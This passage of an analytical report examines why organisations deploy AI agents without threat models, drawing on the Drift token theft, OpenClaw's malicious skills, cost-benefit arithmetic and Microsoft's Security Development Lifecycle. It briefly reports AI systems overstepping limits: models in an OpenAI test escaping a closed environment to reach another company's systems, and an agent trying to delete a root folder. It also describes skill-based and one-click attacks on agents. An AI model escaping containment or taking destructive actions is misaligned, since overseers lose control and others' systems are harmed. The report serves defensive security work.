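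The number of victims is uncertain. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". That figure may include companies that lost no data, but it may also leave out some victims, since Larsen gave it when Google was describing only thefts from Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by September that the breach had affected them. This is a minimum, since a company can tell its customers privately or say nothing. CyberScoop wrote that the campaign had compromised hundreds of Salesforce customers, and the evidence probably doesn't support a more precise count.

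Losses also varied a lot between victims. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the breach had exposed one email account but not its Salesforce records.

The thieves did not need to trick the language model to do any of this. A chat window without one would have been just as useful to them if it held the same tokens, and a team that reviewed only the risk of prompt injection would have missed the weakness. The AI still added some risk, because a sales agent is more useful when it can look up customers, book meetings and send email, and each of those connections adds another credential to store.

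Asking "What can go wrong?" about the place where Drift kept its tokens would have exposed the risk. Under STRIDE, a stolen token is information disclosure at Drift and then spoofing at the customer, where the thief poses as Drift. Customers could have asked the same question about their own side of the connection. Salesloft told them after the breach that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of IP addresses. A rule that rejected the token from any other address would have stopped much of what the investigators saw, although thieves with access to Drift's own servers might have found a way round it. Customers could also have given Drift access to fewer kinds of record.

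Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first thefts. Drift went offline on 5 September and came back on 16 September with shorter login sessions, stronger authentication for privileged staff and narrower access rights. Mandiant's work with Salesloft included a "Rapid Threat Model Assessment" of Drift. Salesloft may already have had a threat model, but if so, it was evidently not good enough to rely on in September.

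Salesloft's Trust Center now lists annual penetration tests, outside audits, cyber insurance and a scheme for reporting flaws. Some of these may have started after the breach. Even if all of them predated it, a customer could not have learned from the list where Drift stored its tokens or what a thief could do with one.

### OpenClaw: an agent that employees installed themselves

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by the programmer Peter Steinberger, who first called it "WhatsApp Relay" and later Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It can read and answer email, manage files, browse the web and run commands. By 30 January 2026, about two months after he started, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of interest among programmers) and had drawn two million visitors in one week, according to Steinberger's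 announcement, quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026).

Employees used OpenClaw at work. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) reports that staff at 22% of Token Security's customers were using it, though those customers are not a random sample of companies. The figure counts companies with at least one user, so it could reflect a very small share of staff. If only one employee in a thousand had installed OpenClaw, a company with 250 employees would have a 22% chance of having at least one user. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* provides some independent support. The security company detected hundreds of these agents on its business customers' machines, which is not many for a whole customer base, and describes them as shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval.

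An employee's copy of OpenClaw could access most of what the employee could. Balilti describes someone who connects it to the company's Slack and then asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent does what the employee wanted, and no attacker is involved. But the answer leaves the company through a personal device and a consumer messaging app, and the security department sees none of it.

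By default, OpenClaw accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, which was sensible. But the security company Bitsight found that many users ran it on rented servers, opened it to the whole internet and worked around the warnings, according to Enterprise Security Tech. TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* reports that Bitsight found more than 30,000 exposed copies. The program also accepted a one-character password. Other defaults were harder to defend. OpenClaw stored access tokens as plain text, and it ran commands outside a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits the damage a program can do, unless the user set one up.

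Add-ons, called skills, caused the most trouble. Anyone with an old enough GitHub account could publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and a skill ran with all the agent's privileges. ClawHub's automatic check looked for suspicious words, such as "stealer" or "keylogger", in a skill's name and description. It did not examine the code, so a malicious skill could pass by leaving those words out.

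MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated several of the early cases. Its dates and the project's own documents give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher finds hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet |
| 26 January | Researchers demonstrate a poisoned skill, and exploit a weakness in the registry to make it look popular |
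| 30 January | Steinberger announces two million visitors in a week |
| 1 February | A researcher shows that one click on a malicious link can give an attacker control of the computer |
| 2 February | VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reports hundreds of malicious skills |
| 4 February | OpenClaw dates the first draft of its threat model |
| By 9 February | ClawHub scans new skills for malware |

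Estimates of how many skills were malicious differ. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) counted hundreds within a few days. TechRepublic cites 12%, from Koi Security. Bitdefender found nearly 900, or almost 20% of the registry, and traced 354 malicious skills to a single account. The registry was changing quickly, so scans on different days would give different results. The percentages are shares of the skills on offer, and the share among skills people installed may differ.

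Asking "What can go wrong?" about the boundary between ClawHub and the agent would have exposed this weakness. The project's developers did ask it, and in OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) they rated the risk from malicious skills as critical, citing "No sandboxing, limited review". Steinberger had also announced on 30 January that the project had published some security models that week. The developers took security seriously, but most of this work came after the software had become popular.

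OpenClaw began scanning skills in early February, after the reports of malicious ones (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). ClawHub now blocks skills that the scanner flags as malicious and rescans the rest daily. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that a skill asking the agent in ordinary English to do something harmful would not match any virus signature. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had missed between February and May. That is far fewer than the earlier count of nearly 900, though the two searches are not strictly comparable.

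OpenClaw's developers could not have covered the workplace problem in a threat model because they had no way to know what a particular employee would connect to the agent. The employer knew which systems mattered but often didn't know that the agent was there. In February, Microsoft (2026) advised companies not to run OpenClaw on ordinary workstations. It told those that already had it to find every copy, check which accounts each one used, and work out which inputs could influence its actions. A threat model starts with roughly these questions, but these companies were asking them about software already in use.

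### Whether a threat model would have caught them

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A shared database or an unchecked registry can seem a more obvious danger after an incident than it did before. A threat model can easily contain twenty threats, and after an incident people remember the one that came true. It is fairer to ask whether anyone had pointed out the weakness beforehand, and whether a team would have ranked it high enough at the time to act on it.

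The Replit incident easily meets the first part of this test. In a forum thread called *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, users ask for separate databases, and someone replies that Replit does not directly support them. The thread is undated, but it probably predates Replit's introduction of separate databases, because the reply would make little sense afterwards. Keeping live data away from experiments was also ordinary practice long before AI agents. A competent reviewer would almost certainly have raised the lack of separation.

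It is less clear whether Replit would have acted on a threat model. The company could already see that customers wanted two databases, and it had kept one because that was simpler. A threat model might have made the danger more vivid by showing an agent that runs its own commands connected to the database. Replit might equally have recorded the shared database as an accepted risk. It started rolling out a fix within days of the deletion becoming public, which suggests that priorities had held it back more than technical difficulty.

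In the Drift case, a reviewer would very probably have listed stolen tokens as a threat, because any service that stores thousands of customers' credentials is an obvious target. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Without that explanation, nobody can say with confidence that a threat model would have prevented the break-in. It could more plausibly have reduced the damage by prompting Salesloft to narrow the tokens' permissions, check the addresses they were used from, and set an alarm for when a token suddenly exported large numbers of records.

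OpenClaw is the best test because its actual threat model is public. The draft of 4 February lists 22 threats and rates the remaining risk as high or critical for 12 of them. Malicious skills are in the top group, so the method gave high priority to the threat that mattered most. But the developers already knew about that threat. One of the registry's word filters contains the name of a specific malicious add-on, which they had presumably come across by then.

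The same draft also underrates the risk of someone tampering with the agent's settings. It rates this risk as medium because an attacker would need local access to the computer. Three days earlier, the researcher with the one-click attack had shown that a web page could change those settings from outside. The developers may have fixed that flaw by 4 February, but their reason for the rating no longer held. People who knew the system well made this mistake even with such recent evidence, so a team working in December, before any of the attacks, would probably have made a few more. Specialist organisations also misjudge what an agent may do. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models it was testing had left a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts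 AI models.

*ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, argues that OpenClaw's problems came from its design and that isolated patches could not have solved them. It cites the unvetted registry, the plain-text credentials, the trust placed in anything on the same computer, and running everything in one program. Threat modelling is good at finding such problems because they show up in a diagram. The argument is persuasive for the registry and the credentials, but weaker for the one-click attack, which combined design choices with an ordinary software flaw that a code review or penetration test might have been more likely to find.

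Finding a design problem also doesn't remove the reason for the design. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the more access people give these systems, "the more fun and interesting they're going to be", and also the more dangerous. OpenClaw's documentation already included a warning that no setup was perfectly secure when an agent could run commands on a computer. Many users had presumably seen a warning like this and went ahead. A written threat model would have given a careful employer a reason to forbid or isolate the software, but I doubt it would have put off many of the two million visitors.

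### Deployments that leave no incident report

Three incidents cannot show how much threat modelling reduces risk, even if all three systems lacked a threat model at launch. If 90% of agents go live without a threat model and threat models make no difference, the chance that three randomly chosen incidents would all involve agents without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To learn anything from the pattern, researchers would need to know how many agents ran for a year without trouble, and how many of those had a threat model.

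Almost nobody publishes cases where an agent resisted an attack. A retailer whose support agent refuses a forged refund request has nothing to announce, and often doesn't know that anything happened. Many failures go unreported too. Lemkin described his lost database in public, and Replit's chief executive replied there. A less prominent customer might have got a refund and an apology by email. The publicised incidents are therefore a poor sample of both failures and successes, and the surveys of agent incidents do not fill the gap.

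The Drift breach partly avoids this problem, because the same thieves had the same opportunity to attack many customers at once. Some of those customers had to publish statements even though little or nothing had happened to them. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. Other customers had given Drift access to their Salesforce records, and hundreds of them appear to have had data stolen.

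The vendor's failure was the same for every customer, so the difference in exposure came largely from what each customer had allowed the agent to access. This comparison is better evidence than any of the three incidents provides alone, and it supports least privilege quite strongly. It supports threat modelling only to the extent that threat modelling leads companies to grant less access. Sophos may have left Salesforce unconnected because someone had thought about stolen tokens, or because its sales team had no use for the link.

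## Why organisations deploy first

A company that launches an agent without a threat model may have decided that one would cost too much, or may never have considered one. Economic explanations, based on who pays for a failure and who profits from speed, fit companies that made a decision. Organisational explanations, such as unclear ownership or missing skills, also fit companies where nobody made one. The two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions about which agents go without a review and what would change that.

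| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Losses fall on other people | Reviews are rarer where customers or strangers would pay for a failure, and more common once the law moves that cost to the firm |
| Being early pays | Vendors fighting over a new market skip more reviews than firms automating their own paperwork |
| Buyers cannot see security | Careful vendors cannot charge more for their care, and buyers go by brand |
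| Nobody owns the risk | Agents assembled from several teams' work go unreviewed even where a review would be cheap |
| Staff build agents outside IT | The security department does not know about the unreviewed agents |
| Skills are scarce | Teams are surprised by what a review finds, and templates and training lead to more reviews |
| Existing controls seem to be enough | Teams skip reviews of agents built on technology they trust |

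Several of these can be true of the same company, and a short calculation helps to show how they combine.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a firm has an agent ready to launch and could hold it back for a security review. For the firm, the review pays if

s × Δp × L > b × d + c

L is the loss from a serious incident, Δp is how much the review lowers the probability of one, and s is the share of the loss that the firm bears. On the other side, b is the weekly benefit of running the agent, d is the number of weeks the review delays the launch, and c is the cost of the review.

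As an illustration, if an incident would cost £6m, the firm would bear half of that, and a threat-modelling review would cut the probability of an incident by five percentage points, the firm's expected saving from the review is 0.5 × 0.05 × £6m, or £150,000. If the agent is worth £50,000 a week and the review costs £30,000 and delays deployment by four weeks, the firm would give up £230,000 to save £150,000, so it skips the review. But customers and other outsiders bear the rest of the loss, and including their share brings the expected saving to £300,000. Skipping the review therefore leaves the firm and outsiders together £70,000 worse off on average.

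| What changes | Saving to the firm | Cost to the firm | Does the review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £150,000 | £230,000 | No |
| The firm bears the whole loss (s = 1) | £300,000 | £230,000 | Yes |
| The delay falls to two weeks (d = 2) | £150,000 | £130,000 | Yes |
| The review itself is free (c = 0) | £150,000 | £200,000 | No |
| The review causes no delay (d = 0) | £150,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
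| The firm thinks the review would cut the risk by only one point (Δp = 0.01) | £30,000 | £230,000 | No |

The firm would threat model before deploying if it bore about 77% of the loss, or if the delay fell below 2.4 weeks. Making the review free doesn't change the decision, because most of the cost comes from waiting. Threat modelling the retailer's support agent took an estimated two working days of staff time, so most of a four-week delay would be spent waiting for a reviewer, answers or fixes. A team that did the same work while building the agent might lose no time.

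The calculation leaves out the cost of any controls the review leads the team to add. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost of controls, and 12 said that controls can make an agent perform worse. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is", one developer said. In the example, a control that reduced the weekly benefit by a tenth would cost £260,000 over a year, more than the review and the delay combined. A team that expects the review to lead to such a control has a reason to avoid the review.

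The calculation also leaves out competitors and attackers who adapt, as does the more formal economic model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026).

### Losses that fall on someone else

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology. His best example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless and fraud became an epidemic. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

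This is fairly good evidence because banks with the same kind of machine behaved differently under different rules, though the countries surely differed in other ways. It also suggests that liability improves the quality of security work but may not increase how much firms spend on it.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that someone might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. A company whose chatbot can send phishing messages to strangers is in much the same position, because the strangers lose the money.

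The IBM interviews fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues found that developers dealt with risks to the product and the business before they considered users' privacy or job losses. Developers paid more attention to harm to outsiders when it would also cause the company legal or commercial problems. Eleven of the 35 interviewees weighed the consequences of breaking regulations, and one prioritised leaks of personal data because clients always worried about them. But this support is indirect, because the interviews covered how developers ranked risks and provide little evidence about whether anyone delayed a launch.

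Sharing the loss between two companies can also leave neither with enough reason to act. Suppose the vendor and the deployer would each bear half of the £6m. Each would save £150,000 from a review that costs £230,000, so each declines, although together they would save £300,000. They could split the cost of one review, but they would need a contract to do so, and the deployer would need a way to check the vendor's work.

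### Early launches and buyers who cannot judge

A software product often becomes more valuable as more people use it, costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy, and is expensive for customers to leave. Markets for such products tend to end up with one dominant firm. Anderson concludes that a philosophy he associates with Microsoft, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was perfectly rational. He adds that strict security can put off the outside developers a platform needs by making their work harder.

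b × d understates what a vendor in such a race loses by waiting, because a rival that launches four weeks earlier may keep the customers for years. OpenClaw's registry, which let almost anyone publish an add-on, shows how openness attracts developers, although OpenClaw was free and had no sales to lose.

The race explains less about deployers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents that were live or in a pilot. Higher productivity was a reason for building the agent in 80% of cases, and 52% of the agents served the organisation's own employees. A bank doesn't win a market by automating its internal paperwork a month earlier. If it waits, it loses a month of savings, a real but limited cost. In the November survey of managers, only about a quarter put deploying as fast as possible among their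 highest priorities.

At IBM, ten developers said that work on risks competed with business priorities and nine had put it off under time pressure, compared with the 22 who mentioned engineering costs. The counts show only who raised each subject in an hour's conversation, so they can't rank the causes precisely, but they don't suggest that haste was the main problem there.

Even a vendor with plenty of time may get little reward for being careful. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good cars for sale, each worth $3,000, and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", each worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer about $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which leaves only lemons on the market. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

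In the same way, a vendor that spends four weeks on a threat model can't easily charge more for its product, because buyers can't tell it apart from a rival's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that organisations can now buy agents without any technical expertise, which makes the buyer's position worse.

Buyers who cannot judge a product tend to go by who makes it. Anderson writes that managers often buy products they know are second-rate because buying from a famous supplier makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. The 38% of UK businesses that do not worry much about software security because they buy from established companies may be doing something similar. DSIT also found that only 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, had formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers.

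The market for agents has not collapsed the way Akerlof's used-car market does. Large buyers ask questions, and vendors want their customers to renew. His argument is therefore better at explaining why security earns vendors so little than why a particular firm skipped a particular review. Anderson warns that when vendors pay for independent evaluation, which seems the obvious remedy, they shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

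### When nobody made a decision

If firms only weighed costs against benefits, many more would do the cheap review, which takes two days during development and causes no delay. In the example, it would cost the firm £30,000 and bring in £150,000. The decision to skip even this review needs an organisational explanation.

Limited ownership of risks is one of the better-supported explanations. Lee and colleagues report that 15 of the 35 developers felt limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or in areas they saw as someone else's job. One developer considered regulation outside their concern, saying "I'm the tech guy". Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority. IBM had an AI ethics board and AI governance software at the time, though the researchers did not assess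 how well these covered agents. All 35 developers had also worked on agent risks in some way. Companies with less structure and less interested developers may well do worse, but interviews at one company can't establish that.

There is also direct evidence that teams lack the necessary knowledge. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to a smaller company's system, which uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. Seven of the company's developers then read the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and admitted that the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The developers asked for templates, a short training session, a link to their ticketing system and clear ownership. They had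 not done the threat modelling themselves, so it is hard to know whether they would have kept it up.

The same trial shows that a team can follow a method and still miss a lot. One of the three methods missed prompt injection. All three missed excessive agency (giving a system more power or independence than is safe), which is a serious omission when the system is an agent.

Evidence that staff build agents without IT's knowledge is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff at 26 of them used chatbots without approval, but none of the 27 reported unapproved agents, and several leaders explicitly ruled them out.

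This seems to conflict with Token Security's finding that staff at 22% of its customers were using OpenClaw. The difference may be partly because the Australian organisations are heavily regulated, and at least one had switched off agent features. Their leaders could also report only what they knew about, and an agent on an employee's own laptop is easy to miss. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) predicts that agents will make unapproved software spread faster than ever before, but bases this on argument, not measurement. Agents built by staff probably account for some unreviewed deployments, but nobody has good figures on how many.

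Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that AI also got past review without anyone building anything. Vendors switched on AI features in products the organisation had already approved, and the security team had to catch up. Administrators who "can install anything" installed AI without asking. Slow approval made this worse, since some of these organisations plan and budget in cycles of four or five years, and anyone facing a delay that long has a strong incentive to bypass the process.

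Some teams consider security and conclude that their systems are already secure. Fourteen of the IBM developers gave risks a lower priority when they trusted the underlying model, tools and architecture. One was less concerned about the agent inventing tool calls, saying the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. They expected the system's design to provide security, for example by giving the agent read-only access to data.

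This belief is often partly right, because an agent that can only read cannot delete a database. But it can still reveal what it reads if it has any way to send text out, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. A team that puts Δp at one percentage point when it is actually five will value the review at £30,000 instead of £150,000. The team would have to do part of the review to find out which figure was closer.

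### Why past breaches look cheap

Firms usually guess L from experience, and for most of them that experience has been reassuring. DSIT asked UK businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year what the most disruptive one had cost them. The median answer was £0. For medium and large businesses the median was £30, and about 95% of them put the cost at £10,000 or less. A manager who used £10,000 for L instead of £6m would value the review at £250.

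The figures are low partly because most of these events did little or no harm. The survey includes attacks that never got past a company's defences, and 69% of affected businesses named phishing as their most disruptive type of attack. Costs were higher when an attack had an actual outcome, such as stolen money or lost data. Among medium and large businesses that had such an outcome, the 90th percentile cost was £83,600, although only 47 businesses were in this group.

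Another reason is that common statistics can hide rare, large losses. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which one loses £6m in a year and the rest lose nothing. The average loss is £6,000, but the median and the 95th percentile are both £0, so a firm that saw only those two figures would not guess that a £6m loss was possible. A survey may also miss the one firm that lost money. DSIT's cost figures for medium and large businesses come from 272 of them, and a random sample of that size has about a 76% chance of missing something that happens to one firm in a thousand.

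An average would reflect such a loss only if the sample included one, so it would vary widely from year to year. DSIT stopped publishing average costs in this edition because a few organisations can dominate the total. It warns that the £0 median does not mean the harm is negligible.

The figures also leave out customers' losses, and a firm that went out of business after an attack could not take part. Most of the organisations that Ipsos interviewed in depth did not prioritise tracking what incidents cost, so some of the answers are probably guesses. In a survey of research on the economics of security, Anderson and Moore list poor measurement among the field's main obstacles, since firms struggle to manage risks they cannot measure.

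A manager's own record can be just as misleading. If a review lowers the probability of an incident by five percentage points, it makes no difference in 19 launches out of 20. Someone who skips it will usually see nothing go wrong and may conclude that reviews waste time. Mild incidents can have the same effect. One Australian leader described incidents as "real benign stuff", and another's organisation had not seen enough risk to justify drastic enforcement. Both may have read their own evidence correctly, but they could learn very little from it about rare disasters. The UK figures can't rule out a £6m loss, but none of this shows that such a loss is realistic for any particular agent.

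### The case for a pilot first

Organisations can reasonably argue for deploying an agent before a full review. A design document records what the designers expect people to do with the agent, but people will also do other things. A small, easily reversed pilot can reveal uses and threats that nobody would have written down.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers tried to break agents with lasting memory and email in a live laboratory. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper argues that fixed tests cannot fully capture the risks of agents that remember, use tools and talk to people. Some failures would also be hard to predict through threat modelling. IBM's security staff flagged one developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", which few teams would have anticipated.

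Many teams already limit their agents in this way. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed often released an agent to employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were on hand. One team's agent wrote bug reports for engineers and could not change the live system. Other teams kept theirs in a sandbox, where automatic checks ran before any change reached production. In the wider survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers found these teams largely through their own contacts, and the teams had managed to get an agent working, so they are probably more careful than most.

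A pilot can make a full review worth its cost. Suppose a limited version of the agent brings in half of the £50,000 a week during the review. Four weeks of delay then cost £100,000 instead of £200,000, and the total cost falls to £130,000, which is less than the £150,000 saving. The firm that skipped the review in the original example would now choose to do it, provided the pilot adds little risk.

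The retailer could pilot a version of the support agent that drafts replies and suggests refunds, while staff send the emails and make the payments. Within a couple of weeks, the team would know which emails the agent misreads and what customers actually type into the delivery-notes field. It would also learn whether staff read the drafts before clicking "send", which matters if their approval is supposed to be a safeguard.

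The argument fails when a pilot has few users but broad access. Ten employees testing an agent that can open every customer's record put every customer at risk. Drift's tokens would have been just as useful to a thief if only one salesperson had used the chatbot.

Deploying first also fails when the harm can't be undone. One IBM developer designed an agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone". That works for a changed setting or a deleted file with a backup, but nobody can recall a leaked medical record or a phishing email that a stranger has already opened. The people harmed in those cases are often outsiders who never agreed to take part in a trial.

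A pilot without incidents is weak evidence that an agent can withstand attack, because attackers may not know the pilot exists. The laboratory experiment found so many breaches because participants were invited to look for them. A pilot can also miss rare faults. If the retailer's pilot handled 500 emails, it would have about a 61% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a thousand emails.

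Finally, a pilot may never end. Staff come to depend on the agent, other systems connect to it, and stopping it for a review is more disruptive than delaying the launch would have been. The retailer could avoid this by giving the pilot's login an expiry date and renewing it only after somebody signs off a threat model for the full version.

Even before the pilot, someone has to confirm that it is small and reversible by listing what the agent can read, what it can change and who could send it instructions. For the support agent, that might take an hour, and the list would be the start of the threat model.

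## Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, from 2002 to today

Microsoft's engineers had a threat modelling method, STRIDE, from 1999, years before the company required them to use one. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes a central team that already advised product groups on security. Steve Lipner, who took charge of that team in 2001, recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that it began with two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the bugs, an approach he calls "completely naive". Most product groups kept shipping products before modelling threats, and the company made threat models compulsory only after three years of attacks and complaints.

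### The worms of 2001 and the Gates memo

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In July 2001, one called Code Red infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* puts the damage at more than $1 billion, and Microsoft's customers bore most of it. Another worm, Nimda, followed later that year.

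Microsoft started to share the loss when some of those customers reconsidered what they bought. Michael Howard, one of its security engineers, recalls in Microsoft's anniversary collection that the worms made some customers rethink using its web server software. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, Swoyer (2002) reports that an analyst at the research firm IDC said users had complained loudly for a long time and was surprised that Microsoft was only then hearing them.

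On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) prints the whole memo. His reason was largely commercial, since Microsoft was betting on .NET, a new platform for internet services, and he thought people would not use it unless they trusted it. The memo began Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

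Gates was also backing something his engineers had already started. In late 2001 the .NET team, between one and two thousand people, had stopped its normal work to look for security flaws. Lipner's group then proposed the same for Windows. As he tells it, nobody senior ever approved or rejected the plan, and soon they were "shutting down Windows". He told DevX in 2002 that the effort would not have reached every development group without the company-wide initiative.

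### Two months without new features

In the last week of January 2002, about four trainers taught 8,500 people at Microsoft how to write secure code. On 1 February, everyone who worked on Windows stopped developing features. They wrote threat models first, then reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could switch off or run with fewer privileges. A database recorded which developer had signed off each file.

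Lipner's team also used the threat models to decide what to examine first. They gave top priority to the sample code that came with Windows. It did not run as part of the product, but outside programmers copied it into their own applications, so a flaw in a sample would end up in software that Microsoft had never seen.

Lipner remembers the two months as chaotic, with trainers only one step ahead of the developers and threat-modelling practices that were "immature and pretty awful". Even so, Gates wrote a year later, in a letter reproduced in CRN's *Gates Memo*, that threat analysis had found half of all the bugs identified in the push. He did not explain how Microsoft attributed bugs to each activity, so the figure is a rough guide at best. But it suggests that even badly run threat modelling found many bugs in software that nobody had examined that way before.

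In July 2002 Gates told customers that the pause had lasted nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. In a January 2003 letter he wrote that Microsoft had spent more than $200 million on Windows security during 2002, which presumably includes the cost of the pause. Datamation, after speaking to the head of Microsoft's security unit, attributed the $200 million to the ten weeks of the push, but Gates's letter does not connect the two.

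Even $100 million probably understates the cost of stopping. Divided among 8,500 engineers, it comes to about $11,800 each, or two months' pay at roughly $70,000 a year. That covers little of the overheads and none of the sales that Microsoft lost or postponed because Windows Server 2003 came out later. But Redmond Channel Partner calculated that $200 million was only about 4% of what Microsoft spent on research and development, so Microsoft could absorb the delay more easily than most companies could have.

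### The lifecycle, stage by stage

A one-off pause would not have changed how Microsoft built its next product. In 2004 Lipner's group asked senior leadership to make the process permanent and mandatory. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, agreed before the scheduled time was up and said there would be no more discussion. The Security Development Lifecycle took effect on 1 July 2004.

The Security Development Lifecycle applied to any software that would handle personal or sensitive data, run in an organisation or connect to a network. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives games for very young children as an example of exempt software. Howard said the process covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*).

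The table combines the 2005 description with the more detailed release rules in Microsoft's *Phase 5*, guidance from 2012.

| Stage | What had to happen | Hold over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers took a security course every year | None directly, though managers tracked attendance up to vice-presidents |
| Requirements | The central security team assigned an adviser, who set milestones with the product team | The adviser later had to sign off the product |
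| Design | The team listed everything an attacker could reach and wrote a threat model for each component | The final review could not begin until someone had reviewed the threat models |
| Implementation | Developers followed coding standards, scanned and reviewed the code, and fed it malformed input to see if it broke (fuzzing) | The final review could not begin until the team had run the required tools |
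| Verification | During beta testing, the team went through new and old code again | Known flaws above a set severity blocked approval |
| Release | The central team carried out a final security review | Without its approval, the product could not ship unless executives intervened |
| Support | The team fixed flaws that outsiders reported and looked for their causes | None, since the product was already out |

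Guided by the threat model, developers took special care over the code that blocked the worst threats, and testers attacked that code first. Lipner's team, which ran the lifecycle, ranked threat modelling as its most valuable part, although Lipner and Howard describe this ranking as the team's opinion. Penetration testing came only at the end, as a check. If it turned up many flaws, the team had to find out which earlier step had failed.

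For the final review, the security team questioned the developers, checked that the threat models were current and that each known threat had a countermeasure, and re-examined bugs that someone had dismissed as harmless. This could take from a few days to six weeks. The adviser could pass the product outright or with exceptions for the team to fix in the next version. If the adviser and the team could not agree, the adviser withheld approval and they wrote a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report went to the executive who ran the business and the one responsible for security.

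Executives could still ship a product against the security team's advice, but they had to read the team's objection first. Developers could not avoid a dispute with the security team by keeping quiet. Under the guidance, falsely claiming that a product had passed or was exempt counted as an immediate failure.

Under the 2012 guidance, a team had to meet privacy requirements before any public release, including alpha and beta versions, but could leave the security requirements until the final release. That gap matters more now because an online service can have real customers and data for years while its maker still calls it a preview, whereas a boxed product spent a few months in beta.

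### What the bulletin counts can prove

Microsoft measured its progress mainly by counting security bulletins, the notices it published when it fixed a flaw. Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system to go through most of the Security Development Lifecycle, and Microsoft compared its count with its predecessor's. It also compared the counts for two other products before and after each received an update containing the results of its security push.

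| Product | Source | Period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | Microsoft | First 320 days on sale, critical or important only | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | Microsoft | 15 months either side of the update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | Microsoft | 21 months either side of the update | 7 | 1 |
| Windows 2000, then Windows Server 2003 | Naraine | Not stated | 62 | 24 |

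A fall from 40 bulletins to 9 is 78%, while a fall from 62 to 24 is 61%. The larger counts may include less serious bulletins or cover a longer period. If the period is the only difference, bulletins issued after the first 320 days fell from 22 to 15, or by about a third. The early gain would then have faded as researchers spent more time on the new system, though 15 bulletins are too few to be sure.

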